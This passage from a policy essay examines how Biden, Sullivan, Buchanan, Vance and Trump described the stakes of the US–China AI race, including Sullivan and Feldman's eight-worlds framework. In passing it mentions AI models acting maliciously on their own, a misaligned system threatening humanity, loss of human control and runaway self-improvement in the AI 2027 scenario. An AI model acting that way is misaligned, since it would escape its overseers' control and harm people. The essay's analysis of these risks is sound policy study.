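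Support for the existential reading is harder to find, in either sense. Biden ordered tests for models that act maliciously on their own, and he acknowledged that AI could do harm without anybody intending it, but he did not write that it might destroy humanity. Neither he nor Sullivan said that America's independence was at stake.

### How CSIS and CNAS read it

Allen and Goldston thought that NSM-25 revealed a motive the administration had mostly kept private. When the administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, its written justification concerned the Chinese military, particularly weapons of mass destruction. Some allies found this inadequate for a policy that reversed 25 years of American practice. According to Allen and Goldston, the larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI, which allies could now read about in an official document. If they are right,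 the administration acted on this belief for two years before publishing it. That is a reason to suspect that its public statements in 2024 were also milder than its private ones, although claiming "strategic importance" is still much weaker than claiming that AI could give a country a decisive lead.

Officials told CSIS that they had drawn inspiration from early Cold War strategy papers, including NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a huge build-up of nuclear and conventional arms in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. Allen and Goldston called the comparison imperfect, because Biden was not proposing an arms build-up. The comparison also fits poorly with the reading that a lead would be decisive, because NSC-68 was written after the Soviet Union had broken America's monopoly on the bomb.

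At a CSIS event on 9 December 2024, Allen told Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, that the administration was "wrestling openly" with what might come of AGI, though the word does not appear in NSM-25 (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Buchanan described a shift from narrow systems to general-purpose ones "without getting into the AGI discussion", and said that such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". Perhaps he was being discreet, but he was also arguing that the case for NSM-25 does not depend on AGI arriving.

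None of the CNAS annotators mentioned AGI either. Sam Howell came closest to treating a lead as decisive when she wrote that the first country to develop and deploy powerful new technologies "will gain the upper hand". She meant the upper hand in deciding whether people use those technologies to protect or undermine democratic values, and she was writing about quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI. Her example of a world shaped by Chinese technology was the surveillance system in Xinjiang. Bill Drexel highlighted the order to write guidance on engaging with competitors, and noted that talks with China had so far produced no tangible action.

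Commentators outside these two think tanks read the memorandum similarly. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, thought it showed an administration taking the threat of losing the AI race seriously. That is fair, but it doesn't specify what losing would involve. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant on emerging technology, told FedScoop in *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* that Biden's team had taken "a very, very broad view of national security", ranging from science funding to spying.

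### Trump's replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left NSM-25 formally in place for more than 16 months. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that soon after taking office he ordered senior officials to terminate Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. It is unclear how closely agencies followed the memorandum in that period, because a president can informally tell them to stop carrying it out. Shaw had predicted in January 2025 that Trump would drop the provisions on bias and keep those on foreign threats and electricity, and that he might find it simplest to replace the whole document.

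Trump did so on 5 June 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated, and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The second charge fits events better than it fits the text of NSM-25, in which Biden told purchasing officials to secure a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive. Anthropic's Claude had been the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, and in early 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

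Several specialists thought that Trump's new policy resembled Biden's. In his half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw "more continuity than change." He had helped to write the Biden-era policies, so he may have been inclined to see them survive. But Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break. Horowitz's co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, did identify one real change. National security agencies would now test models themselves instead of relying on voluntary tests by a civilian standards body. The privacy group EPIC was much more hostile, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* it accused Trump of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

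Trump dropped Biden's objective of building international rules and his order for guidance on engaging with competitors. The public text no longer contains a test for models that can automate the development of other dangerous models. Trump added an instruction, absent from the public part of NSM-25, for the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology. Like Biden, he did not mention AGI, superintelligence or China, and he promised a classified annex.

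Trump promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Biden had used "decisive" about radar, not AI. Taken literally, Trump's phrase is closer to the decisive reading than anything in NSM-25. But it comes at the end of a passage about purchasing, supply chains and training, and Trump told agencies to review their guidance every year to keep up with the technology. This suggests an advantage that America has to keep renewing. He also did not suggest that China could win such an advantage by getting there first.

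## What Biden's advisers said as they left office and afterwards

In December 2024, Ben Buchanan was still avoiding the subject of AGI when he explained Biden's national security memorandum. Three months later, after leaving the White House, he discussed it for an hour on a podcast. Jake Sullivan had begun to speak more freely before that, in his last week as national security adviser, and in 2026 he published an essay on what America should do if superintelligence turns out to be possible. Both men had helped shape the official documents, so their statements outside government are a useful check on those documents.

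### Sullivan's warnings of January 2025

At a White House briefing on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest national security threat the next administration would face. He said China or Russia would be easy answers, but he chose AI because of the speed and scale with which it would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

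With three days left in the job, Sullivan telephoned Axios to say more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarized his message as a warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. The columnists supplied the most alarming language, including "God-like powers" and "potentially existential". Sullivan's own words were milder. He said that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and gave three examples: lethal weapons in many more hands, mass disruption of jobs, and an avalanche of misinformation. All three could happen even with America well ahead of China. He also said that he was not "an AI doomer", and that Trump should try to agree a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping.

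The column's best evidence about China comes from background conversations with Biden's "high command". The columnists wrote that every one of these conversations came back to China, and that the officials, unusually blunt in private, "basically" said nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first. This is a paraphrase of unnamed people in a column written to alarm readers, and it can't be literally true, since the same administration insisted on clean power for data centres and sent experts to Geneva to discuss AI risk with Chinese officials. But it fits the conclusion of Allen and Goldston of CSIS that the administration's main reason for the chip controls was larger than the one it published.

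### Buchanan on AGI and why America should get there first

After leaving office, Buchanan called Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, and they recorded an interview that was released on 4 March 2025 as *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan told him that "extraordinarily capable" systems would arrive in the next couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president.

Buchanan disliked the term AGI, but offered what he called the canonical definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He wasn't sure that anyone would build quite that within four years, but he expected something close to it, with great breadth and the ability to beat humans in some fields. When Klein asked whether such systems could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan said yes, "or key parts" of those jobs. The episode's title is therefore bolder than what he said.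 He was confident about something like AGI, based on trend lines he had followed in the White House, and did not hint at any secret evidence.

Klein remarked that reaching AGI before China seemed to be the one goal in AI policy that nobody disputed, and asked why it mattered. Buchanan said that AGI would bring "profound" economic, military and intelligence capabilities. He then quoted John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech about going to the moon, in which Kennedy argued that space science has no conscience of its own, and that only from a position of preeminence could America help decide whether space became a sea of peace or a theatre of war. Kennedy was arguing for influence over how people use a technology, and did not claim that the country in second place would be finished.

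Klein then asked for a picture of a world in which China got there first. Buchanan picked what he called a narrow case, spying and hacking, and his reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A country with much better AI can break into more of its rival's computer networks, and defend its own better.
2. It collects far more information than its analysts could ever read.
3. AI reads it for them. Buchanan said the United States already lacks the people to look through all the satellite images it takes, so software that can pick out the important ones is worth a great deal.

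Buchanan said he would not want to live in a world where China could do this and America could not, and he felt the same about other areas of national security. Klein suggested that if a shortage of analysts now makes one more intercepted message worth little, AI will make every message worth having by removing that shortage, and governments will want to spy more. Buchanan agreed, and said that this made legal limits on surveillance more important.

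He never said whether America could recover from such a loss, but his general remarks on hacking suggest that it might. He expected a transition period in which attackers would have the advantage against old systems, such as 20-year-old power-grid computers. He also expected AI to help programmers write safer code and catch intruders. On this security-loss reading, a country that fell behind during the transition could suffer badly and still repair its defences later. He was vaguer about the economic gains, and the discussion of the economy was mostly about American jobs.

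Buchanan wanted export controls to slow China down so that America could "spend that lead on safety", and on coordination, possibly with China. This assumes that the leader has time to spare. Someone who expected a fast takeoff, in which a few months decided the winner, might think any pause reckless, but might also see those months as the last chance to make the system safe.

Klein thought that cutting off China's supply of chips was bound to look hostile. Buchanan replied that refusing to sell a rival your most advanced technology is not a declaration of war, or even of cold war. He conceded that Beijing probably saw the restrictions as more hostile than he did and that the chipmaker Nvidia lost some revenue, but he thought national security justified the policy. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had shaken the American stock market in January 2025,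 did not change his mind. He said its engineers were very good but still short of computing power. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, cheaper models would follow behind the frontier ones, and he wanted America to win at both.

### What the White House had done to prepare

Klein asked Buchanan what he had done about this if he had seen it coming. Buchanan listed the export controls, an order Biden issued in his last days in office to speed up power and permits for data centres, and the AI Safety Institute with its voluntary tests. The closest thing to regulation was the rule that the biggest developers share their safety-test results. Some chief executives had estimated that complying took one employee one day.

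Buchanan had much less to offer on jobs. He said he had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but any serious response needed Congress, and that "was just not in the cards". The work therefore remained more an intellectual exercise than a policy one. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and asked whether there had been no meetings and whether nobody had asked Claude for a list of options. Buchanan said they couldn't have used Claude because the government was still working out its own rules on AI, which Klein found slightly damning.

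The interviewer's larger complaint was that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, and then "things get a little hazy" when he asked what to do. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a response to the interview, made much the same complaint in its title. Buchanan's defence was that one can see where a line on a graph is heading without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He said chip controls were an exception because they would help in almost any future and the government could impose them early.

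This defence has some merit, because a bad law passed in haste could have done lasting damage, and Congress would probably not have passed a good one. But the defence also limits what we can infer about how high Buchanan's colleagues thought the stakes were. They acted forcefully on China's access to chips but barely touched American companies or the labour market, as an administration would if it took AGI seriously as a possibility but had not yet reorganized itself around it.

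### Doubts about the premise

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, disputed the interview's premise that AGI would arrive soon. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he wrote that Klein had declared AGI "pretty much imminent" with too much certainty, though he agreed that it would matter a lot when it came.

When AGI arrives matters a good deal for China policy. If it is two years away, keeping chips from China today may determine who builds it. If it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the export controls will mostly have cost American companies sales. Sceptics can also point out that a trend line doesn't show what obstacles lie ahead. Some of Klein's and Buchanan's confidence came from people at AI companies, who had told the White House that AGI was coming much sooner than it thought, and who benefit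 when governments believe that.

Buchanan acknowledged the view that such forecasts are corporate hype or speculation, but said that the trend lines had looked very clear to him at the White House, when he was not working for a company. Sullivan's answer was better, because it does not depend on the forecast being right. He said in August 2025 that powerful AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" that a government had to plan for, but that it was not certain even by 2030.

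Evidence since then supports both sides. Klein reported that people at software firms expected AI to write most code by the end of 2025 or 2026. By Anthropic's own count, AI was writing most of the company's code by May 2026. But Chan and colleagues report debugging failures by GPT-6 that are hard to reconcile with an ability to do almost any cognitive task. Buchanan's deadline is the end of Trump's term, in January 2029.

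### Sullivan on a race without a winner

Sullivan gave that answer to Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in his most detailed interview on AI and China after leaving office. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent, and had phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists called it totally credible, and others were less impressed.

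His statements about winning were more direct than anything in NSM-25. Speaking of AGI and superintelligence, he said he would like to see the United States "win that race", and that he did not want to hand China the chips to "get there first and use it against us".

Labenz asked what exactly Americans had to fear from China, a question to which he said he had never gotten a great answer. Sullivan gave four examples. Subsidized Chinese exports could hollow out American industry. China had hidden malware in American water, power and pipeline systems. It was carrying out perhaps the largest peacetime military build-up in history. And in 2019 it had pressured the National Basketball Association after the general manager of the Houston Rockets voiced support for protesters in Hong Kong. If the whole world ran on Chinese AI, Sullivan said, Beijing could penalize anyone for what they said, and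 that would threaten "the American way of life".

These are losses of industry, security and freedom. The loss of freedom comes close to an existential threat, in the sense of a threat to national independence, but Sullivan was describing coercion that gets worse as dependence grows. His example was a sports league that gave in to commercial pressure. He used the word "existential" for the danger from AI itself, which he put in a separate category alongside security, economics and society. He called that danger "too imponderable at the moment", though he insisted he took it seriously.

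Sullivan said there would be no end state in which "one side just wins and the other side loses", and that America and China would have to live alongside each other as major powers. He pointed out that China had already caught up in a number of military technologies that America refused to sell it. But he also wanted to make sure that no other country got so far ahead that it could "put us at risk and there's nothing we can do about it". This concern is in tension with his first claim, because if a rival could gain that kind of advantage, there could be an end state after all.

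Labenz asked whether stability required both countries to renounce "strategic dominance". Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound evasive, but said he preferred some ambiguity to a declaration either way because nobody yet understood what the technology would make possible. He did say that American policy should not be to use superior AI to force regime change in China, which is what Labenz thought an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed.

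### Eight possible worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, propose a method for dealing with this uncertainty. They argue that people who disagree about AI policy often disagree about the future without noticing it, and that three questions would reveal this.

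- **Does AI reach superintelligence?** They define this as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is brilliant at some tasks, poor at others, and stops improving for a while.
- **Is it easy to catch up?** Rivals might steal a model, or train a weaker one to imitate it. Or they might find that the model is useless without the chips, data and experts behind it.
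- **Is China racing to the frontier?** It might prefer to let America pay for the breakthroughs and then sell cheap copies.

Two answers to each question make eight worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Emergency mobilization, the strictest export controls, talks on loss of control |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, share access with allies, slow down for safety |
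| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, harden infrastructure, keep superintelligence from terrorists |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences or block others |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Long-term industrial policy, fast adoption, export controls |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Entrench the lead, concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad as a pillar of foreign policy |
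| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

In this scheme, how bad it would be to lose to China depends on which world we live in. The decisive reading requires superintelligence and, in its strongest form, a rival who can't catch up, so it fits Worlds One and Two. In World Three the follower soon catches up, but Sullivan and Feldman warn of a "window of vulnerability" before then, which is close to the security-loss reading. They compare World Eight, where the competition is mostly over markets, to the contest over 5G mobile networks.

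In World One, superintelligence is possible, latecomers struggle to catch up, and China is pursuing it as fast as it can, so whoever reaches it first could gain enduring technological, economic and military advantages. The two authors say Washington might need a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military-style secrecy and emergency powers over industry. It would have to choose between one national laboratory, which is easier to guard, and several competing ones, which might succeed sooner. It would also work with allies to tighten export controls at every stage of chipmaking, as far as they could be enforced, and protect data centres from theft and sabotage.

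The United States would also have to talk to Beijing, because both governments would be rushing to build something they might be unable to control. They might agree to slow down, but Sullivan and Feldman think such a deal would be fragile, since each side would distrust the other, struggle to monitor it, and gain a great deal by cheating.

If America won, it would have a short time to decide "whether to take steps to prevent others from reaching the same capability". The paper doesn't specify those steps. They could presumably include sabotage or military force, so this is a very large decision to cover in one sentence. If China won, America would have to "manage and mitigate the harms". That is surprisingly mild for the most dangerous of the eight worlds, and it implies that America would still exist and be able to manage them. The paper does mention the view that the leader's advantage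 would compound until nobody could catch up, but it attributes this view to "some" and treats it as an extreme case.

The same measures could backfire in World Seven, where China copies every breakthrough within months. Secrecy would achieve little, and strict export controls might keep American systems out of markets that Chinese systems would then fill. Sullivan and Feldman suggest giving away safe versions of important models instead.

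They want officials to decide which world is most likely, plan for it, and insure against the worst ones, but they don't pick one themselves or give any odds. This is a more orderly version of Sullivan's position from October 2024, when he wanted the government ready for every scenario. It is good advice for a planner, but it leaves unclear how likely he thinks a permanent Chinese victory is.

A few months later, in *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) rejected the idea of a race to a finishing line and wrote that the contest with China "has no end date". World One, at its extreme, does have a finishing line, so he probably didn't consider it the most likely future. He also put AI alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and described failure as an erosion in which American industry would weaken, the US military would deter less, and fear of Chinese retaliation would limit what the United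 States could do.

Sullivan gave the danger from AI itself more prominence in his later writing than in his 2024 speech. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he imagined a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, "threatening grievous harm to humanity". This was one of his arguments for government talks with China, which he thought should go on while the two countries competed.

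Buchanan became less sure that America would stay ahead. In late 2025, he and Tantum Collins warned that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits and that this could erode or even end US dominance, according to a podcast description from Foreign Affairs. They called for a grand bargain between the technology industry and the government. In February, the presenter of CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) introduced Sullivan as saying that America was at serious risk of being overtaken by China.

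### Why they spoke more openly

After leaving office, Buchanan and Sullivan spoke more frankly about China and about when AGI might arrive, but not about whether the loser could recover. Buchanan did not tell Klein that a Chinese lead would be permanent, and Sullivan told Labenz that neither side would simply win.

The advisers' statements probably changed mostly because they no longer had to clear their remarks. The best evidence is Axios's report of the private conversations, because those officials still had the same jobs and the same information as when they spoke in public. Diplomacy gave them another reason for discretion. Sullivan recalls that it took more than a year to get China to join a one-sentence statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a presidential memorandum about beating China to AGI could have made that harder.

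New evidence is also part of the explanation. Buchanan said in March 2025 that the trend was even clearer than it had been in 2023 and 2024. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released Deep Research. Klein thought the report it wrote him in minutes was at least as good as the median report his own teams could produce in days. But Buchanan also said the trend had looked clear from inside the White House, so new evidence can't be the whole explanation.

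Buchanan said that he saw AGI coming and that it was never going to arrive during his term. He may well have been right on both counts, but a listener should discount the claims a little, because the first earns a former official credit for foresight and the second gives him an excuse for not having a plan.

A new employer is less likely to explain these statements. Klein cited the fact that Buchanan did not work for an AI company as a reason to trust him. Sullivan went to Harvard, though Axios reported as he left office that he wanted to work on AI in the private sector. He also had a possible political motive, as he now had a new administration to criticize, and by August 2025 he was complaining that Trump's chip sales contradicted Trump's own plan. In *The Tech High Ground* he called America's lead in advanced computing "one of the most decisive advantages" it has, but the sentence attacked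 the relaxation of export controls, which gave him good reason to use a word as strong as "decisive".

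## Vice President Vance: the Paris speech of February 2025 and later remarks

Vance has described the danger from Chinese AI in two different ways. In a prepared speech in Paris in February 2025, he warned of lost growth and of countries buying their networks from dictators. Three months later, when a columnist asked him about pausing AI, he raised the possibility of enslavement.

### "AI opportunity"

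Vance spoke on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, at the AI Action Summit, which Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi hosted together. It was the third big international meeting on AI, after a series that began with the British summit Harris attended in 2023. Vance alluded to that summit in his opening. His subject, he said, was not AI safety, as it had been at that earlier meeting, but "AI opportunity". The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), runs to about 15 minutes and makes four main points:

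1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and America would be the partner of choice for countries and businesses that wanted to use AI.
2. Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs in the United States.

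Vance said the United States led the world in AI and had every layer of the technology stack, from chip design to applications. He wanted companies to build the most powerful systems in America, with chips designed and made there, and he invited other countries to join in.

Vance spent longer on regulation. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said this new industrial revolution would never happen if rules deterred innovators from taking risks. He complained about the European Union's laws on online content and data privacy. He was also suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules, because such rules might protect them from smaller competitors. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that this didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

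Vance predicted that AI would make workers more productive, but said "It will never replace human beings." He said almost all of its immediate uses, in fields from law to medicine, would supplement people's work. This is hard to reconcile with an expectation of AGI, which Buchanan told Ezra Klein three weeks later could replace a lot of skilled people. Vance may only have been reassuring voters, but if he meant it literally, he was not expecting AGI and would have had little reason to worry about who built it first.

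The words "AGI", "superintelligence" and "China" do not appear in the transcript. Vance came closest to the first two when he spoke of "frontier algorithms" and "the most powerful AI systems", phrases that could describe the best products of any year.

### Hostile states and their customers

Vance referred to China without naming it. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data, and spread propaganda that undermined other nations' security. He said the administration would block such efforts, "full stop", protect American chips and AI from theft, and work with allies to close off ways for adversaries to acquire "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

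Vance then warned the allies about the cheap, subsidized technology that authoritarian regimes exported, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", which he said everyone knew. Buying it, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to dig in and seize the country's information infrastructure. He was almost certainly referring to China, whose companies are the best-known sellers of both kinds of equipment.

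Vance warned of two main dangers in Paris. One was that governments would paralyse a promising industry, a harm America or Europe would do to itself. The other was that America's partners would tie themselves to authoritarian suppliers. Neither danger involves China winning by building a better system first. A country can also get out of a bad supply contract, though this may be slow and expensive. Britain decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks and gave operators until 2027 to do it.

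This mostly supports the economic reading, though the passage on theft and military intelligence gives some support to the security-loss reading. Vance wanted America to keep its lead, but he did not say what would happen if it lost it. To keep the lead, he offered to give up only precautionary rules, which he thought harmful anyway, and some goodwill in Europe.

In one passage, Vance suggested that more than the economy was at stake. He closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". Holding back on AI, he said, would damage not only growth and share prices but "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and America's founders began. Taken at face value, this means that free government itself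 is at stake. But he blamed the danger on timidity and did not mention a rival, and invoking the founders is a common way to end a speech.

### How people read the speech

Most commentators at the time thought the speech was about Europe. The Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) called it a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and described a three-way rift between a hands-off America, a Europe tightening its rules, and a China expanding AI through state-backed companies. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance "made waves" with European officials and technology leaders and refused to sign the summit's final statement. AP News' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), an analysis of his debut abroad, described his message to other countries as a choice between getting on the "Trump train" and being left behind.

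Admirers described the speech in much the same way but approved of it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised its "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) summarized the speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

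Later commentary on the speech gave China more prominence. *The Real AI Race*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, quoted the "gold standard" line as part of Washington's growing preoccupation with beating China. That describes the policy fairly, though Vance's sentence was about winning customers. NIPP, a defence policy think tank, called the speech the administration's "operational pivot" and said the United States was now committed to an "economic and technological" race. This description fits the Paris speech well, but not what Vance said in May.

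### "Enslaved": the Douthat interview

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance for his podcast, *Interesting Times*. They talked mostly about other subjects, which RealClearReligion (2025) listed as deportations, tariffs and the influence of Vance's faith on his politics. Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance had read *AI 2027*, the scenario of runaway AI that Sullivan had also looked into.

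Vance did not dismiss the idea of a pause, but he worried that China might not pause too, in which case Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

Vance used similar imagery in Paris, where he talked about chains and a master. There he was describing other countries that had chosen a cheap supplier and could have chosen America instead. In the interview the victims are "all" of us, including Americans, who lose their freedom because their own country stopped and its rival didn't, rather than through a contract. The loss sounds permanent, because enslaved people can't leave the way a customer can. This is the existential reading in its national sense. It also implies something like the decisive reading, since China would have to turn a lead in AI into control over the United States.

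"Mediated" could mean something milder. Perhaps Vance imagined a world in which everyone has to use Chinese systems to work, trade or find information, and Beijing decides what they may say. That would resemble the Chinese coercion Sullivan feared, and a country might reverse it by building its own systems.

The answer also shows what risk Vance might accept to stay ahead. Douthat had asked about the existential danger to humanity from AI that nobody controls, and Vance answered with the danger of subjection to China. He was weighing the two dangers against each other, which he had not done in Paris, and he suggested that fear of China might be a reason to keep developing AI even when the systems were not working as intended.

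### Would a pause lead there?

Vance's fear would come true only if China overtook America during the pause and then turned its lead into lasting control.

The first step is plausible if the pause is long, because openly available models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But Arbel and Tokson, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Utah, argue that American progress speeds up China's. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If Chinese laboratories rely on American ones to this extent, an American pause would slow them down too, at least until they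 reached the frontier. After that they would have to make advances on their own, which Arbel and Tokson think they could do.

They are more sceptical about the second step. They argue that AI has no finish line, and that a country could win such a contest permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, an America that fell behind could copy China's advances and would still have its own nuclear deterrent.

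They allow one possible exception, a lead that compounds through recursive self-improvement. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but there is little evidence either way. Vance's sentence looks exaggerated unless he expects a fast takeoff, and in Paris he had talked as if he didn't.

### Vance in 2026

By 2026 Vance was talking more about what AI might do to people. In May he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". In a podcast interview that Lotz reported in September (*Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, 2026), he said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Lotz noted that this contrasted with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres.

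Vance still did not want to slow AI development. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the industry had to slow its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Vance told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but he found it "a little bit weird" that so many leading AI companies were begging the government for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. He had made nearly the same argument about incumbents in Paris. In May 2025 he had objected to a pause because of China, but now he questioned the motives of the people proposing one.

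His remarks on China were calmer too. In November he told Fox News that the way to be tough on China was to reindustrialise America, not to bare one's claws and start a war, as TRT Haber's *ABD Başkan Yardımcısı Vance, Trump'ın İran'la savaşın sonsuza kadar sürmesine izin vereceğini* reported in Turkish. He wanted the country to depend less on supply chains that China controls. In similar remarks to other conservative hosts, he told Michael Knowles that China was ahead only in its willingness to build new power supplies, according to Rambler's *Вэнс*, and told Glenn Beck that America was ahead and that keeping its dominance was critical for military defence, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. All this fits the economic and security-loss readings, since a country can make up a lag in power supply by building more power stations.

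Vance spoke on 1 December at Samford University, a Christian college in Alabama, four weeks after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections and while he was weighing a run for president (PBS News, *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*, 2026). "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine," he said, on the condition that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, which quoted the remark, took "superintelligence" to be the administration's new name for AI. That is probably right, since he used "S.I." for the present age in the same speech. If so, he was not predicting that machines far more capable than humans would be safe.

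Vance had already defended free speech in connection with AI in Paris, where it was one of his four points, although The New Republic also thought this later defense was his first. At Samford he extended the complaint to the makers of nearly every major AI model, accusing them of building secular and progressive views into their models' answers, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

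He had changed his mind more about workers. In Paris he expected them to get higher wages and better benefits. At Samford he still said that robots would not take every job, but he warned that AI could cause enormous inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to the Greek outlet Newsit's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς για τις ενδιάμεσες εκλογές* (2026). The servitude he warned of was now economic and came from AI at home. Voters' anger about the economy gave him an obvious reason to say this. In September, Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, had already called his stance a "half-skeptical act" for Republicans who wanted to move beyond Trumpism.

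### The speech or the answer?

The Paris speech is better evidence of what the administration wanted. Vance had prepared it for heads of government, and its themes of American exports and light regulation returned in the AI Action Plan that July. But the speech could understate his fears, because he was also trying to sell American technology to his audience. Telling them that the country with the best AI might enslave the others would have made that harder, even if he believed it.

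The interview has the opposite weakness, because Douthat chose the subject and the dramatic premise, and Vance had to reply on the spot. Vance's refusal to rule out a pause deserves some weight because it went against his side's interests. His line about enslavement was more convenient, because it supported the policy of not slowing down that he had defended in Paris.

Vance's remark to a journalist about national subjection would count for much more if he had kept repeating it. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 gave him an ideal opportunity, but he talked about a Trojan horse instead. He had evidently thought about national subjection and found it plausible enough to mention, but his other remarks on China are consistent with seeing it as a rival that America can outbuild.

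## Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and related documents

Trump made dominance in AI official policy on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In it, Trump told officials to review everything they had done under Biden's order on AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

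"Dominance" is a stronger word than Biden's "leadership", but Trump did not define it. He took his definition of AI from federal statute, so the policy isn't limited to frontier models. He mentioned neither China nor AGI and didn't explain what the country would lose if someone else dominated. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another order he signed that December, again cited national and economic security, and added "dominance across many domains".

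### The largest ecosystem

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who was acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. They wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, uses "security" instead of "military" in that phrase.

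Their recommendations come under three pillars:

- **Innovation.** Remove regulations, encourage open models, get companies and the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and pay for research.
- **Infrastructure.** Speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, expand the electricity grid, and train the electricians and technicians to build it all.
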